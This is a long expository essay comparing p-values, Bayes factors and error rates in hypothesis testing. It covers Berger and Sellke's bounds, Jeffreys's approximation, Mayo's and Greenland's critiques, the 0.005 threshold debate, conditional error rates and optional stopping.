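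The gap arises because a p-value counts all results at least as extreme as the observed one. Berger and Sellke compare this to a scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light. The light means the true weight is 100 or more, which is better evidence of a heavy object than an ordinary reading of 100. Similarly, a Bayesian who learned only that z was at least 1.96 in either direction could give the null a probability as low as 0.048. But the researcher knows that z was exactly 1.96, the least extreme value in that range.

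Few effects are exactly zero, so critics of this argument often dismiss point nulls as unrealistic. Berger and Sellke answer that a point null can stand for a narrow range around zero. *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses* (Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, 2001) says the approximation is good if the range extends less than a quarter of a standard error to each side. A quarter of a standard error is 0.025 in the running example, but it would be 0.0025 with 10,000 readings. An analyst with that many readings who regards an effect of 0.01 as negligible needs a different test.

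### A bound that needs only the p-value

Sellke and colleagues also found a simple formula for the strongest evidence that a p-value can represent. They treat the p-value itself as the data. If the null is true, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so its density is 1. If the null is false, small values should be more common. A convenient family of densities with this property is

f(p) = ξ p^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1

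The Bayes factor against the null, for a given ξ, is f(p) divided by 1. To find its largest value, set the derivative of log f(p) with respect to ξ to zero:

1/ξ + ln p = 0, so ξ = −1/ln p

This value of ξ is below 1 only if p is below 1/e, or about 0.37. Substituting it into f(p) gives

BF10 ≤ 1/(−e p ln p)

The limit is 2.5 for p = 0.05, 8.0 for p = 0.01 and 13.9 for p = 0.005. In the running example it is 2.6. The limit holds for any prior over ξ, because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

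The bound also covers a much larger class of alternatives, those under which small p-values become more concentrated near zero as the range narrows. For example, the share of p-values below 0.01 that are also below 0.005 must be at least as large as the share of p-values below 0.1 that are also below 0.05. Many ordinary alternatives appear to meet this condition, but not all do. Some symmetric priors with two separate peaks give a Bayes factor of 3.4 at p = 0.05, which exceeds the bound. For symmetric priors with a single peak, the formula is a close approximation but not a strict bound, since the Bayes factor can reach 8.2 at p = 0.01.

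This formula and the limits in the table can show that evidence is weak, but not that it is strong. With a p-value of 0.001, for example, the Bayes factor against the null could be as high as 53, but it may be much lower. Berger and Sellke concluded that a sensible test of a point null needs some subjective judgement about the alternatives, and suggested reporting the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors.

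### Converting a p-value into a Bayes factor

Harold Jeffreys had found an approximate value for the Bayes factor in the 1930s, instead of a limit. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, explain how it works and test it. If the data are precise compared with the prior, the likelihood is a narrow spike at the estimate, and the marginal likelihood under H1 is close to the prior's density there. For a unit-information prior, and an estimate that is small compared with the spread of single observations, this gives

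BF01 ≈ √n · exp(−z²/2)

For two-sided p-values below 0.10, the exponential is roughly 3p, so

BF01 ≈ 3p√n

In the running example this is 3 × 0.046 × 10, or 1.4, the same as the exact value for τ = 1.

The approximation rests on several assumptions:

- The estimate varies approximately normally around the true value.
- The prior is proper and smooth, and gives the estimate a positive density.
- The standard error is small compared with the prior's width, or the prior is nearly flat around the estimate.
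- Any nuisance parameters either have vague priors or carry little information about the tested parameter.
- Nobody has adjusted the p-value for multiple comparisons.

A narrow prior can violate the third assumption. If the prior in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as the standard error, the approximation based on the prior's density at the estimate gives a BF01 of 1.0, but the exact value is 0.52.

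Aust and colleagues compared Jeffreys's method with standard Bayes factors for 704 published t-tests and 39 published comparisons of two proportions. They used the general version of the method, which allows other priors, and gave it the same prior as each standard Bayes factor. For the t-tests, the two methods differed by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples. The methods also agreed closely for the proportions, where the p-values alone had no clear relation to the Bayes factors. Jeffreys thought an error of a factor of 3 would seldom matter. That is reasonable when the evidence is overwhelming, but when the Bayes factor is near 1, such an error can turn a result that favours neither hypothesis into one that many researchers would report as support.

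### One p-value, many strengths of evidence

Jeffreys's formula contains √n, so the same p-value is weaker evidence against the null in a larger study, except in very small samples. Aust and colleagues calculate that p = 0.01 favours an effect by 3.7 to 1 with 50 observations but favours the null by 3.6 to 1 with 10,000. The textbook label "strong" for p-values between 0.001 and 0.01 matches similar labels for Bayes factors only at about eight observations.

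*Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to tests of several parameters at once and applied it to 71,126 results from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Of the 30,790 results with p-values of 0.05 or less, 4,088 had Bayes factors that favoured the null, 487 of them by more than 3 to 1. The paper estimates that in 35.5% of the significant results, the evidence for an effect was no stronger than 3 to 1. In one trial, a training programme for primary care staff appeared to lower patients' long-term blood sugar, with p = 0.01, but the Bayes factor was 3.0 in favour of no effect.

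Velidi and colleagues call the 4,088 results candidate Type I errors, mainly because, for a wide range of significance levels α, such results make up a share of all results that is close to α. This is weak support because a 5% level limits false rejections to 5% of the true nulls, not 5% of all tests, and many of the nulls were probably false, since 43% of the results were significant. The prior is also a problem. One flagged result came from a trial of electronic vaccination reminders, with p = 0.0026 and a Bayes factor of 1.07 for the null. A reminder might raise vaccination by a few percentage points, but a unit-information prior puts most of its probability on far larger effects. With a prior suited to reminders, the Bayes factor could have favoured an effect.

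### Should the threshold be 0.005?

In 2018 the economist Daniel Benjamin and many co-authors, including James Berger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, proposed lowering the usual p-value threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. The philosopher Deborah Mayo examines their reasoning in *Why significance testers should reject the argument to “redefine statistical significance”*, a post on her blog Error Statistics. According to the proposal, p = 0.005 corresponds to Bayes factors of about 14 to 26 against the null. The lower figure matches the limit from the formula above. The higher one comes from an alternative that puts half its probability 2.8 standard errors above zero and half 2.8 below, because the estimate is that far from zero when p = 0.005.

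The proposal also assumed prior odds of 10 to 1 against an effect. A Bayes factor of 2.5, the most the formula allows at p = 0.05, would leave odds of 4 to 1 against an effect. Even the most favourable Bayes factor for p = 0.005 gives odds of only 2.6 to 1 in favour of an effect, as the psychologist Richard Morey pointed out to Mayo.

A stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect. Mayo notes that a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level has only a 50% chance at 0.005. Restoring the 80% chance takes about 70% more data. She imagines that a company whose technology is under investigation for health risks would be delighted if regulators adopted the stricter standard.

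The psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied in 2018 that researchers should justify their significance level case by case. This fits Neyman and Pearson's view that the investigator must balance the two types of error, and it suits Mayo's example, where missing a danger may be worse than a false alarm. But it gives researchers more work and more freedom, and a level they justify after seeing the data does not limit errors. A single lower threshold is also flawed as a measure of evidence, because it ignores sample size. With 10,000 readings and a unit-information prior, a result with p = 0.005 favours the null by 1.9 to 1.

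Neither proposal has visibly changed what researchers report. Patra and Jha cite an analysis of biomedical papers up to 2025. It found that in every year since 1998, 94% to 98% of the papers with p-values included at least one of 0.05 or less. Others have called for abandoning statistical significance. But in 2021, a task force convened by the president of the American Statistical Association affirmed that p-values and significance tests are valid tools if researchers apply and interpret them properly.

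### When p-values and posteriors agree

The conflict can disappear if the question is whether an effect is positive. George Casella and Roger Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, studied tests of whether θ is at most 0 or greater than 0. They argue that most experimenters want to know whether a new treatment is better, not merely whether it is different.

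In the running example, the one-sided p-value is 0.023, which is also the posterior probability that θ is at most 0 under a flat prior. A normal prior centred on zero gives 0.023 if its standard deviation is 1, 0.037 if it is 0.2 and 0.079 if it is 0.1. Casella and Berger proved that for normal data, and some other common types, the p-value equals the lowest posterior probability of the null under any symmetric prior with a single peak at zero. The p-value therefore matches the Bayesian result least favourable to the null, and an analyst who expects small effects should be less confident that θ is above 0 than the p-value suggests. For some other types of data, the p-value lies inside the range of posterior probabilities that these priors give. A single observation of 5 from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution has a one-sided p-value of 0.063, while the lowest posterior probability is 0.044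 or less.

Casella and Berger blame the disagreement in point-null tests on the lump of prior probability at zero. In the running example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 puts half its probability below zero and half above, and the posterior probability of "at most 0" is 0.023. If the entire lower half is moved to exactly 0 and the upper half is left alone, the null still has a prior probability of one half, but its posterior probability becomes 0.42. This is because the observed average of 0.2 fits negative values far from zero very badly but fits zero moderately well. Casella and Berger show that, for a fixed prior on positive values, concentrating the null's share at zero favours the null as much as possible, and they doubt that such a prior can be impartial.

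James Berger later agreed that Fisher's and Jeffreys's numbers are often similar in one-sided tests, and said the conflict arises in tests of precise hypotheses. The dispute is therefore partly about which question researchers are asking. Aust and colleagues distinguish a test of direction, which asks whether an effect is positive or negative, from a test of existence, which asks whether there is any effect. With a flat prior, the data in the running example favour a positive mean over a negative one by 43 to 1. With τ = 1, the same data favour a mean of exactly zero over a nonzero mean by 1.4 to 1. These results are compatible because a small positive mean and a mean of zero could both explain why the average was not negative.

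A lump of prior probability at zero makes sense when the effect could well be exactly zero, as with precognition or with Haldane's genes on separate chromosomes. It makes much less sense for comparing two drugs that both work, since their effects almost certainly differ a little. Choosing between the two tests therefore takes subject knowledge, as does choosing the width of the prior.

### Is the posterior the right standard?

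Mayo goes further than Casella and Berger, arguing in Error Statistics' *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2014) that the disagreement between the p-value and the posterior counts against the posterior. She imagines an official who reports that two studies of 100 fish each found toxin levels significantly above the permitted mean, with p-values of about 0.02. A critic replies that the evidence is weak because the null hypothesis, that the levels are safe, started with a probability of one half. When the official asks why it did, the critic repeats Berger and Sellke's argument that nobody would be impressed if a hypothesis that started with a probability of 0.1 were rejected. Mayo finds it odd to give a hypothesis a high prior probability so that rejecting it will seem more impressive.

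The fish example favours Mayo's side because its question is one-sided, and nobody has particular reason to think the mean equals the legal limit. It does not refute Berger and Sellke's bounds, which concern hypotheses where zero is a special value. But it does expose a weakness in their defence of even odds, since a prior should reflect how plausible the hypothesis is, not how persuasive rejecting it would be.

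Mayo also allows for sample size, by having testers report which discrepancies from the null the data support, and not just that some discrepancy exists. Suppose that z = 2 in two studies, one with 100 readings and an average of 0.2, the other with 1,600 readings and an average of 0.05. The first study gives good evidence that the true mean exceeds 0.05, since an average of at least 0.2 would occur only about 7% of the time if the mean were 0.05. The second gives poor evidence of this, since an average of at least 0.05 would then occur half the time. Like Jeffreys's formula, this procedure shows that a fixed p-value means less in a larger study, but it does so without a prior. It does not measure support for a mean of exactly zero, but Mayo does not regard that as a tester's aim.

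The statistician Stephen Senn, in a comment on Mayo's post, says that requiring p = 0.05 to mean a posterior probability of 0.05 confuses units. If a hay fever medicine is suitable only for children who weigh at least 30 kilograms, it would be absurd to object that hardly any child of 30 months weighs that much. Senn argues that the important threshold for the posterior probability is 0.5, below which the null is less probable than the alternative. By this standard, Berger and Sellke's calculation supports rejecting the null at p = 0.05 with 20 readings, when the null's probability is 0.42, but not with 50, when it is 0.52. Senn's point therefore removes much of the apparent conflict between p-values and posterior probabilities in small samples, but little of it in large ones.

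### Surprise and relative support

Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, avoids the comparison with posteriors by reading the p-value as a measure of surprise. The surprise in bits is

s = −log₂(p)

Each bit adds as much surprise as one more head in a row from a fair coin. A p-value of 0.046 gives 4.4 bits, slightly more than four heads in a row, and 0.005 gives 7.6 bits. A p-value of 0.05 looks modest on this scale, which doesn't require an alternative hypothesis.

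Aust and colleagues use coin tosses to show how surprise differs from relative support. If a coin is fair, five heads in five tosses have a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 5 bits of surprise. A coin with two heads makes that result certain, so the data favour it over a fair coin by 32 to 1. Another explanation is that each toss starts with heads up, which experiments suggest raises the chance of heads to about 51.5%. The data favour this explanation over a fair toss by only 1.17 to 1, although the surprise is still 5 bits.

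If the fifth toss is tails instead, the one-sided p-value is 0.19, which is 2.4 bits against a fair coin. But a two-headed coin can't land tails, so the data conclusively favor a fair coin over a two-headed one.

In Greenland's view, a p-value cannot overstate the support for one hypothesis over another, because it does not measure that support. The criticism applies to how people use p-values. Berger and Sellke anticipated this reply. They answered that people test hypotheses to find out whether they are true, and said they knew of no elementary textbook that taught how weak the evidence is at p = 0.05. The surveys that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed suggest that the misreading is still common. A researcher who takes p = 0.05 as strong support for an effect over a plausible point null is overstating the evidence.

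### Why a large p-value is not evidence for the null

The same distinction matters for non-significant results. A p-value above 0.05 can mean either that the null is true or that the study was too imprecise to detect an effect, and researchers often overlook the second possibility. Dienes (2016), in *How Bayes factors change scientific practice*, checked one issue of a leading psychology journal and found that 32 of its 34 articles treated a non-significant result as support for no effect, with no other justification. This mistake can be dangerous. Dienes cites the antidepressant paroxetine, which was at first declared not to increase the risk of suicide in children because the observed increase was not significant, although later work showed that it did.

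Suppose 100 readings average 0.05 in one study and four readings average 0.25 in another. Both studies give z = 0.5 and p = 0.62, but with τ = 1 the Bayes factor for the null is 8.9 in the larger study and 2.0 in the smaller one. Under Jeffreys's approximation, the Bayes factor for the null is at most √n, so four readings could favour the null by at most about 2 to 1, even if they averaged exactly zero. The Bayes factor also depends on the prior. If the analyst expects effects of about 0.1 and sets τ to 0.1, the larger study favours the null by only 1.3 to 1.

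High power, meaning a high chance of detecting an effect of a given size, does not solve the problem. Dienes describes a replication with a power of well over 95% to detect the original effect, a 4.8-point difference in error rates. It found a difference of 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.1 and p = 0.24. When Dienes used the original effect to set the scale of the prior, the Bayes factor was 0.79, which hardly favours either hypothesis, although many readers would call this a failed replication. The same replication also measured reaction times, and found a difference of 0.2 milliseconds where the original had been 37. This result was also non-significant, but its Bayes factor was 0.19, or about 5 to 1 in favour of no effect.

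Frequentists can also show that an effect is negligible, using an equivalence test. As Patra and Jha explain, the researcher chooses in advance the largest effect that would be negligible, then tests whether the data exclude anything larger. For the 100 readings that average 0.05, the usual test at the 5% level checks whether a 90% confidence interval, here from −0.11 to 0.21, lies entirely within the negligible range. It does if effects up to 0.25 are negligible, but not if the limit is 0.1. The researcher needs no prior but must know which effects matter. Passing the test supports the conclusion that the effect is small, but not that it is exactly zero.

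## Does a p-value have a long-run error rate?

The significance level α, which the researcher fixes before seeing the data, is the long-run rate of rejecting null hypotheses that are true. Confusing the p-value with α leads to the claim that a researcher who rejects a null hypothesis with p = 0.01 runs a 1% risk of error. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), for example, says that the p-value can be thought of as the probability of erroneous rejection.

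### What the significance level guarantees

Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, compares Fisher's approach with Neyman's on ten readings that give z = 2.3 or z = 2.9. Fisher would report p = 0.021 for z = 2.3 and p = 0.0037 for z = 2.9. Neyman, testing at the 5% level, would report an error rate of 0.05 for both.

The 0.05 is a property of the rule. For every α that a laboratory might fix in advance,

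P(p ≤ α | H0) = α

because the p-value is uniformly distributed when the null is true. Out of 100 true nulls, about five give a p-value of 0.05 or less, and one of those five gives 0.01 or less. (For some kinds of data the probability is below α, and *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) accordingly states the guarantee with "at most".) The experiments need not be repetitions of one another. The guarantee covers all the true nulls that anyone tests at the 5% level.

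A p-value of 0.01 doesn't imply a 1% error rate. Suppose a laboratory tests at the 5% level and, whenever it rejects the null hypothesis, reports the p-value as its risk of error. It will reject 5% of true nulls. The p-values for those false rejections are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so they average 0.025, half the actual rate. Berger and Sellke pointed this out in 1987. Reporting p-values this way violates what Berger calls the frequentist principle, that in repeated use of a procedure the average reported error should be no lower than the average actual error.

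Berger wrote in 1985 that reported p-values "can be given no long-run frequency interpretation", a claim that Mayo quotes and disputes in *P-values as Frequentist Measures*. Hubbard and Bayarri (2003) agree with Berger in *Confusion Over Measures of Evidence (p's) Versus Errors (α's)*. They blame textbooks for merging two incompatible theories without telling students, and they show that Fisher rejected interpreting p-values as error rates. Fisher wrote in 1929 that a 5% level does not mean a researcher "allows himself to be deceived once in every twenty experiments". Hubbard and Bayarri say that for someone who tests at a fixed level, it matters only whether p is below α, not how far below.

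They would like researchers to stop comparing p with α. That goes too far, because "reject if p is at most α" is the same test as Neyman and Pearson's when α is fixed in advance, as they concede. The statistician Kenneth Berk, commenting on their paper, suspected that the whole disagreement might be about the word "prespecified".

### Choosing the level after seeing the data

In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2025) describe an epidemiologist who sets no significance level before a drug trial. She rejects the null at the 1% level if p is 0.01 and at the 5% level if p is 0.05. If she does this for any p-value up to 0.10, she will reject 10% of true nulls, so her error rate is 10% whatever level she announces.

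The proposal to lower the usual threshold to 0.005 could spread a milder version of the mistake. Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, imagine a field in which some journals require 0.005 and others accept 0.05. A researcher who gets p = 0.003 sends the paper to a strict journal and claims significance at the 0.005 level. If she had gotten p = 0.03, she would have chosen a lenient journal and claimed significance at the 0.05 level.

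Suppose she and her colleagues test 1,000 true nulls in this way. About five have p-values up to 0.005 and another 45 have p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. The total of 50 false rejections is what a 5% level allows, so the harm lies in the stricter claims. Hemerik and Koning measure it by counting each false rejection as 1/α, where α is the level the researcher claimed, and averaging over all the true nulls. With a fixed level of 0.05 the average is

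(50 × 20)/1,000 = 1

which means that the claims are accurate. With two levels to choose from it is

(5 × 200 + 45 × 20)/1,000 = 1.9

so on average the claims understate the risk by nearly half. If the researcher always claims α = p, the average is infinite, because very small p-values lead to very large values of 1/α.

Readers of a published p-value may still apply different significance levels, as long as each reader chose a level before seeing it. Someone who wants to act on the exact p-value has no such error guarantee. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a funder who wants to invest more in a drug the less likely it is to be useless. If the trial had α = 0.05 and gave p < 0.001, the company can still promise only a 5% false positive rate. Hemerik and Koning suggest registering α before the study or using e-values, which allow researchers to choose α after seeing the data if they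 accept a different kind of guarantee.

### How many results near 0.05 come from true nulls?

Sellke and colleagues showed how misleading the error-rate reading can be by simulating a long series of independent drug trials. The data were normally distributed with known spread, and half of the drugs had a negligible effect. Among the trials with p very close to 0.05, at least 23% involved a drug with a negligible effect, and the share was typically close to 50%. For p close to 0.01, the share was at least 7% and typically close to 15%. These minimums hold whatever the sizes of the other drugs' effects.

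The running example shows where the 23% comes from. Suppose 10,000 laboratories each take 100 readings of a quantity whose true mean is 0, and another 10,000 do the same for a quantity whose true mean is 0.2.

| Studies | True mean 0 | True mean 0.2 | Share from true nulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| p of 0.05 or less | 500 | 5,160 | 9% |
| p between 0.049 and 0.050 | 10 | 34 | 23% |

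The Type I error rate is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The last column instead shows the proportion of true nulls among the studies in each row. That proportion is much higher in the bottom row because p-values so close to 0.05 are only 3.4 times as common when the true mean is 0.2 as when it is 0. No other true mean gives a higher ratio. If the second group had a true mean of 0.4, nearly all its p-values would be much smaller, and only about four would land in the bottom row. True nulls would then make up 70% of the studies in that row.

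Matthew Carlton, another statistician who commented on Hubbard and Bayarri, complained that they contrast 5% with 22% (their figure for the same minimum) although the two percentages "do not measure the same thing". Mayo makes the same point in *High error rates in discussions of error rates* (2016) and shows that people also confuse the two percentages in the other direction. A tutorial from the software company Minitab printed the 23% under the heading "Probability of incorrectly rejecting a true null hypothesis". That heading describes the Type I error rate, which is still 5% in the simulation.

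The share also depends on what proportion of the nulls were true. Berger cites an estimate of roughly 90% for epidemiology, in which case at least 72% of results with p near 0.05 would come from true nulls. Mayo, in a comment published with Berger's paper, asks how anyone could know such a proportion. Her example is a trial of hormone replacement therapy that found more breast cancer and blood clots, with a supposed p-value of 0.02. The null hypothesis of no added risk could be grouped with those for all treatments, only hormonal drugs, or only studies of women, and the proportion of true nulls would differ each time. Mayo calls it "innocence by association" to discount a risk because other treatments proved harmless.

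This is the reference class problem again. It is a good reason to distrust any exact share, but it doesn't justify going back to reading the p-value as an error rate.

### An error rate that ignores how close the result was

Berger has another objection, which applies to α as well as to p. Wolpert illustrates it in *Testing Simple Hypotheses* with four readings from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean known to be either −1 or +1. The null is −1, and the test rejects it if the readings average more than 0. The average has a standard error of 0.5, so 0 is two standard errors from each possible mean, and each type of error has a probability of about 0.023.

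Now suppose the readings average just above 0. The test rejects the null with a stated error rate of 0.023, although the data are almost equally probable under the two hypotheses. The ratio of their likelihoods, for an average of x, is

p(data | +1) / p(data | −1) = exp(8x)

An average of 0.1 thus favours +1 by only 2.2 to 1, while an average of 1 favours it by about 3,000 to 1, yet the stated error rate is the same for both. The p-value does change with the data, but it makes weak results look strong. It is 0.014 for an average of 0.1, and 0.05 for an average of −0.18, which actually favours the null by 4.2 to 1.

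Frequentists can deal with this by conditioning, which means calculating the error rate only over experiments whose data are about as informative as the actual data. Berger gives an example where almost everyone would condition. Each of two readings is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below an unknown number. If the readings differ, their average is the unknown number. If they agree, the number is 1 above or 1 below them, and a researcher can only guess which. A procedure that takes the average in the first case and always guesses "1 below" in the second is right 75% of the time. But it would be silly to report 75% confidence after seeing two different readings, because the answer is then certainly correct.

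In Wolpert's example, the distance of the average from 0 measures how informative the data are. Consider only the experiments where this distance is 0.1. If the null is true, an average of −0.1 is 2.2 times as probable as an average of +0.1, so 31% of these experiments land on the positive side and lead to a false rejection. For a distance d, the conditional Type I error rate is

α(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(8d))

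| Average | Error rate fixed in advance | p-value | Likelihood ratio favouring +1 | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.37 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.00003 | 2,981 | 0.0003 |

The conditional rates are long-run frequencies. Averaging them over all the distances that occur when the null is true gives 0.023 again. They also equal the posterior probability of the null when the prior odds are even.

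### Berger's proposed unification

*A Unified Conditional Frequentist and Bayesian Test* (Berger, Brown and Wolpert, 1994) proved that frequentists can always arrange this agreement when both hypotheses are simple. *Unified frequentist and Bayesian testing of a precise hypothesis* (Berger, Boukai and Wang, 1997) extended the method to a point null with a composite alternative.

In the 2003 version, the researcher computes two p-values, one for testing the null against the alternative and one for testing the alternative against the null. Two datasets count as equally informative if the larger p-value is the same in both. The researcher rejects whichever hypothesis has the smaller p-value. When the researcher rejects the null, the conditional error rate is BF01/(1 + BF01). Berger presents this as a compromise that uses Fisher's p-values to rank the data, gives Neyman error rates that hold in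 the long run, and gives Jeffreys the posterior probabilities he would have reported anyway.

When nobody has specified an alternative, Berger recommends a formula from Sellke and colleagues. It puts the limit on the Bayes factor from the previous section in place of BF01:

α(p) = 1 / (1 + 1/(−e p ln p))

This gives 0.29 for p = 0.05, 0.11 for p = 0.01 and 0.018 for p = 0.001. The 0.29 is higher than the simulation's 23% because the formula excludes the extreme case in which every real effect is about two standard errors in size. Both figures are minimums. Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that frequentists usually want an upper limit on their errors, whereas this formula gives only a lower limit on the conditional rate.

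Several statisticians who commented on Berger's paper doubted that it offered a compromise. Nancy Reid thought the agreement between Fisher and Jeffreys amounted to having Fisher admit that Jeffreys was right. Subhash Lele suspected Berger of starting from the Bayesian answer and modifying the frequentist method until it matched. Lele's suspicion has some basis, because the data can be grouped in other ways and Berger prefers this one because it produces the match. Some of the other groupings are clearly worse, though. In one test that Sellke and colleagues examine, a grouping based on likelihood ratios gives a conditional error rate of 1 when the evidence against the null is strongest.

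The method is also hard to generalise. Berger concedes that attempts to extend it to more than two hypotheses have failed, and that it works well only with even prior odds. A composite alternative brings back the problem of choosing a prior. In the running example, the rule rejects the null whether the prior standard deviation under H1 is 0.2 or 1, but the error rate it reports is 0.31 in the first case and 0.58 in the second. Berger regards such results as inconclusive and would let researchers declare "no decision" instead.

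### The smallest level at which the data would reject

Defenders of the p-value start from the fact that it is uniformly distributed under the null. Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano, in a standard textbook on Neyman and Pearson's theory, define the p-value as the smallest significance level at which the data would reject the null, and advise researchers to report it. David Cox and David Hinkley, who were closer to Fisher, called it the probability of mistakenly declaring evidence against the null if one regarded the observed data as "just decisive". Mayo (2014), in *Are P Values Error Probabilities?*, quotes both books and concludes that a p-value is an error probability of the method. In the running example, the p-value is 4.6%, and a laboratory that rejected whenever z was at least 2.0 in either direction would wrongly reject 4.6% of true nulls.

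Berger and Sellke accepted this calculation but replied that it describes a rule nobody follows. The laboratory did not choose 4.6% as its threshold before the study, and its next study will produce a different p-value. They therefore denied that good performance in repeated use, the usual justification for a fixed level, also justifies p-values. Mayo answers that the repetitions used to justify a fixed level are often hypothetical too. In her view, the rate matters because it shows how rarely the method would produce such a result if the null were true, which helps a researcher interpret the current study.

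Mayo also thinks critics exaggerate how much Fisher disagreed with Neyman and Pearson. Fisher wrote in 1926 that he preferred to ignore results that failed to reach the 5% level, which sounds like Neyman's approach. Egon Pearson wrote in 1947 that no responsible statistician would follow an automatic probability rule, a view closer to Fisher's. These quotations don't establish whether a p-value has a long-run error rate.

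Much of the dispute is about the term "error probability". Both sides agree that a rule with a fixed α limits false rejections, that the p-value is the α of a hypothetical rule, and that the 23% is not a Type I error rate. Mayo accused Berger of taking over the frequentists' vocabulary. Berger asked why frequentists should have exclusive right to the term and suggested adding "frequentist" or "Bayesian" to it. Mayo later welcomed that suggestion.

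Even with better labels, Berger and Mayo would disagree about what to report when four readings average 0.1. Berger would report 0.31, because it is how often the test errs with data as uninformative as these. Mayo objects that Berger's conditional rates are posterior probabilities under another name, and that his examples are unlike the tests frequentists normally use. Berger is right that the 0.31 needs no prior, since it is calculated only from the distribution of the data under the null. Mayo's first objection is stronger for composite alternatives, where the reported rate changes with the prior. Mayo agrees that a fixed α is not enough once the data are in, but would also report which discrepancies from the null the data support.

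Mayo and Berger disagree about whether a method's error rate can justify a conclusion from a single study. Mayo thinks it can, if the method would probably have exposed an error in that conclusion. Berger wants the reported number to match how often researchers err in actual use, and a p-value doesn't when the observed value is also used as the significance threshold. Lehmann, who wanted to combine Fisher's theory with Neyman and Pearson's, wrote in 1993 that the hardest remaining issue was choosing "the relevant frame of reference", the set of possible experiments over which to count errors.

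## What error rates do Bayes factors have, and does it matter when data collection stops?

Testing a point null with a Bayes factor limits the rate of false rejections, even though researchers who report Bayes factors usually don't promise an error rate. If the null is true, the probability that BF10 ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however often the researcher looks at the data. This holds for any proper prior under the alternative. A laboratory that rejects a point null only when BF10 reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null.

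### Why strong evidence against a true null is rare

The proof is short. List every sequence of readings at which BF10 reaches k for the first time. By the definition of the Bayes factor, each sequence on the list is at least k times as probable under H1 as under H0, so

p(sequence | H0) ≤ p(sequence | H1) / k

An experiment can produce only one sequence on the list, because each one ends at the first crossing. The probabilities under H1 therefore add up to at most 1, and adding up both sides gives

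P(BF10 ever reaches k | H0) ≤ 1/k

The prior on the alternative affects which sequences are on the list, but not the bound. Edwards, Lindman and Savage noted this result in 1963. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves it and examines how far it extends.

Swapping the hypotheses gives a similar bound on misleading evidence for the null, but it holds only on average over the alternative's prior, so the error rate for a particular effect can exceed it. In the running example with a prior standard deviation of 1, if the true mean is 0.1, about 71% of studies with 100 readings would favour the null by at least 3 to 1.

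### A fixed threshold compared with a fixed significance level

If the laboratory analyzes its data only once, its false alarm rate is far below 1/k and falls as the sample grows. The table shows how often a true null would be rejected in the running example, again with a prior standard deviation of 1.

| Readings | Reject if BF10 ≥ 3 | Reject if BF10 ≥ 10 | Reject if p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
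| 10 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 0.07% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.02% | 5% |

The rates fall for the reason behind the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox: a larger sample needs a higher z to reach the same Bayes factor.

This caution makes real effects harder to find. If the true mean is 0.2 and a study takes 100 readings, BF10 reaches 3 or more in 27% of studies, while p falls below 0.05 in 52%. As the sample grows, both rules become almost certain to detect any given effect. The Bayes factor's false alarm rate also falls towards zero, but the significance test still rejects 5% of true nulls unless the researcher sets a stricter level for larger studies.

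### The same six flips with two p-values

The coin sequence in Yudkowsky's dialogue, five heads and then a tail, shows how a p-value depends on the plan for stopping. If the experimenter planned six flips, 14 of the 64 possible sequences have at least five flips the same, so p = 14/64 = 0.22. If the plan was to stop at the first tail, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin takes six or more flips to produce one, which is 1/32, or 0.03, so the same flips are significant.

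The likelihood is the same under both plans. If the coin lands heads with probability f, the probability of this exact sequence is f⁵(1 − f). With a uniform prior on f, the marginal likelihood under H1 is

∫ f⁵(1 − f) df = 1/42

A fair coin gives the sequence a probability of 1/64, so BF10 is 64/42, or 1.5, whichever plan the experimenter had.

The forum post *Eliezer’s example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!* began as an attempt to refute this. The original argument was that the plan must matter because a fair coin would usually have produced a tail, and so ended the second experiment, before the sixth flip. That is true, but the two plans give the same probability to the observed sequence and differ only on sequences that did not occur. A commenter added that a report of "one tail in six flips" would multiply the likelihood by 6 for every f, and that this factor cancels in any ratio.

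The likelihood principle generalises this by holding that two results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about the parameter. Bayes factors satisfy it if the prior is fixed in advance, but p-values don't. The Scientist in Yudkowsky's dialogue defends the p-value on other grounds. He wants an experiment that rarely produces apparent evidence of an effect when there is none, and he thinks an honest report of the data includes the stopping plan. This is a reasonable demand, but how often a procedure would mislead people is a different question from what these six flips indicate about this coin, which is the question the likelihood principle addresses.

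### Looking until the result is significant

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. If the laboratory tests its readings after every 20, up to 100, and stops as soon as p is 0.05 or less, it will reject about 14% of true null hypotheses. If it tests after every 10 readings, the rate is about 19%. Patra and Jha simulated a study with 100 looks at the data and got 37.6%. With no limit on the sample size, a researcher who keeps testing is certain to get p below 0.05 eventually, even when the null hypothesis is true.

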